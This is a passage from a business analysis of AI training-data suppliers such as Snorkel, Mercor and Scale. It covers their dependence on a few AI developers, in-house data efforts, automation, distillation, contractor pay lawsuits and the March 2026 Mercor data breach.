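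Snorkel has not published the equivalent figure, but its past revenue allows a rough estimate. Its run rate was reportedly about $20 million in September 2025. Even if all of that came from businesses and government agencies, it would be only about 5% of today's $375 million. For these customers to account for a quarter of revenue, or $94 million, their spending would have had to grow almost fivefold in a year. That is possible, since Snorkel now builds custom agents and sells finished data to businesses too, but AI developers probably supply most of its revenue, as they do at Mercor.

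A few large buyers can also push prices down or delay orders, even if none of them leaves. If a developer postpones a $20 million order for a quarter, the supplier still has to pay its engineers and keep its experts from signing up with a competitor.

Suppliers reply that other businesses will soon buy much more. Foody argues that companies can take a capable open model and train it further for a fraction of what the leading developers spend, and that each will need data and tests based on its own work. Jai Das of Sapphire Ventures told Riley that AI developers have been the main buyers so far, but he expects this to change as open models improve. Sapphire had just invested in Mercor, so Das had a financial interest in that forecast. The change still has far to go, since the share is only 9% after several years.

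Scale is better evidence that such customers will pay. Its applications business was earning hundreds of millions of dollars in 2025, and in August and September of that year the US Department of Defense signed contracts with it worth up to $99 million and $100 million. The second figure is a ceiling, so the department may spend less. Most of this money also pays for working applications, which take more engineers to build and maintain than a dataset does.

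Snorkel has an advantage with banks, insurers and federal agencies because it has sold to them since 2020 and many of them know its software. But Scale and Mercor, which have more money, are now pursuing the same customers. Snorkel's revenue from businesses and government could therefore grow quickly without becoming very profitable.

Rapid market growth has limited the damage from suppliers' dependence on a few buyers. Meta paused all its work with Mercor in spring 2026 after a data breach, yet Mercor's run rate doubled in four months. If spending had been flat, losing a customer that size would probably have led to layoffs. No supplier has yet been through a year when AI developers cut their data budgets.

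### Developers making their own data

Faisal attributes part of the pressure on suppliers to large AI developers producing more of their training data in-house. Developers know better than anyone where their models fail, and using their own staff avoids revealing those failures to outsiders. Meta has the most extensive publicly known effort, with about 3,000 engineers assigned to make tasks and environments.

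The results so far are a warning to other developers. By June 2026 the 6,500 people in Meta's Applied AI unit were "in open revolt", according to *Inside the revolt at Meta's Applied AI unit* (Stan, 2026). Elite engineers objected to being drafted to label data, and Meta's chief technology officer called the reorganization "atrocious". The same month, after privacy complaints, Meta paused a separate program that collected data from its employees' work to train AI (IBTimes UK, *'Watching Really Smart People'*, 2026).

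In-house work may not be cheaper either. An engineer who costs $400,000 a year and works 2,000 hours costs $200 an hour. Mercor's experts recently earned an average of about $100 an hour. If that is 60–70% of what the customer pays, the customer pays $143–167 an hour, though the comparison is rough because Mercor's average covers many professions. Mechanize pays its engineers more than $400,000, so for the hardest coding tasks an AI developer may save money by hiring the engineers itself.

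This threat varies by subject. AI developers already employ thousands of excellent programmers, and coding data is a large part of what Snorkel sells. They employ few cardiologists or insurance underwriters and would have little for them to do between projects. A supplier can move these specialists from one customer's project to another's, so it makes sense for developers to buy data that requires rare expertise. If Snorkel's revenue comes mainly from coding data, the company is more exposed than a supplier of medical or legal data, but it has not published its revenue by subject.

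### Models that write and grade tasks

The suppliers are quickly automating their own work. Foody reports that Mercor spends three times as much on running AI models as on employee salaries, which don't include pay for the experts because they are contractors. Snorkel also uses models for much of its quality checking.

Automation at first benefits the supplier that does it best, but it may later hurt all suppliers by lowering prices. Suppose a supplier sells a package of tasks for $1,000 and pays experts $600 of that. If models halve the experts' time, the supplier pays them $300 and keeps $700 instead of $400. But once competitors have the same models, they can undercut its price. At $500 a package, the supplier would again keep 40%, and it would have to sell twice as many packages to take in the same revenue.

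A developer could also run models itself to design and check tasks, and buy nothing. This threatens Snorkel more than Mercor, because Snorkel charges for that work as well as for expert time, and developers have the best models for it.

The evidence is mixed but favors suppliers for now. Prices for good coding tasks appear to have risen during 2026, which suggests that models can't yet write them reliably. In Snorkel's own study of rubrics, GPT-5.2 failed to detect the ones that were easy to cheat. But GPT-5.2 is no longer among the best models, and developers can train models to detect faulty rubrics. Programming is again the most exposed area, because models can check their own work there.

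### Distillation

If one developer spends $5 million on legal tasks and its model becomes good at legal research, a second developer can ask that model thousands of legal questions and train its own model on the answers. Through this process, called distillation, the second developer gets part of the benefit without paying the supplier of the tasks.

The leading developers can't do this because they have no stronger model to copy. About five companies buy most of the data, and several of them are among the leaders or close to them. If those five account for 80% of spending, distillation by everyone else could eliminate at most a fifth of the market. The five also distill their own large models into smaller, cheaper ones, but this probably doesn't reduce their purchases, since they were unlikely to buy the same data twice.

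The indirect effect could be larger. Developers pay for expensive data partly to stay ahead, and that lead is worth less if competitors can copy the result within a few months. A developer might then buy less data, or insist on tasks whose benefits are hard to copy through ordinary questions and answers. Spending figures for 2026 show no such cutback.

Distillation also doesn't end the need for further training. In the experiments with a single mathematics problem, for example, a small model distilled from DeepSeek's R1 still improved with reinforcement learning. A developer that starts by distilling other models may therefore become a customer later, when it can gain nothing more from distillation.

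Ordinary businesses can use distillation instead of buying much of what suppliers hope to sell. An insurer that wants a cheap model for routine claims can train it on a better model's answers. But Foody points out that professional work also depends on a company's particular systems, policies and practices. No outside model has learned one insurer's unwritten rules for approving a claim, so the insurer's own experts would still have to supply them. Snorkel's older software was built for this kind of customer.

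### Pay disputes and data breaches

Suppliers in this market generally hire experts as independent contractors, who in the United States have no right to overtime pay and cover their own payroll taxes. Former workers sued Scale in December 2024 and again in January 2025, alleging that it had wrongly classified them as contractors and underpaid them. In May 2025 a contractor brought a similar case against Surge in California. The US Department of Labor dropped its investigation into Scale's pay practices that month, but this did not settle the private lawsuits.

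Losing such a case could be expensive because expert pay is the largest cost. If a supplier pays experts 60–70% of its revenue, and treating them as employees raises that cost by 15%, it would spend another 9–10.5% of revenue, or roughly a quarter to a third of what it had left for everything else. It might raise its prices, but a competitor with a different arrangement with its experts could then undercut it.

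None of these suits is against Snorkel. It also uses contractors, but excluding Californians limits its legal risk. If it really spends a smaller share of its revenue on experts than a marketplace does, a change in the law would also cost it less relative to its revenue.

The most damaging known breach at a supplier hit Mercor in March 2026. Attackers had tampered with LiteLLM, an open-source program that many companies use to connect their software to AI models. This exposed up to four terabytes of Mercor's data, which may have included contractors' personal information and internal files. The hacking group Lapsus$ claimed responsibility, and class-action lawsuits followed. Mercor described the impact as "very limited".

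After the breach, Meta stopped work with Mercor indefinitely, and it is not among the top customers Mercor has since named to investors. OpenAI and Anthropic stayed, which The Next Web suggests could reflect loyalty or a lack of other suppliers able to work at the same scale. Snorkel's customers would find it easier to switch, because several larger companies could take over its orders.

Employees who change jobs can also take information to a competitor. Scale has sued Mercor for misappropriating trade secrets, alleging that a former Scale employee who joined Mercor took more than 100 confidential documents, some about Scale's customer strategy. The allegation concerns Scale's own secrets, but a supplier's files can easily contain its customers' secrets too.

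No public report links Snorkel to the LiteLLM attack or any similar breach. But Snorkel holds the same kinds of sensitive information, because it checks experts' identities and knows which tasks its customers' models fail. If it were breached, it could lose a large customer immediately, while lawsuits over experts' data might take years.
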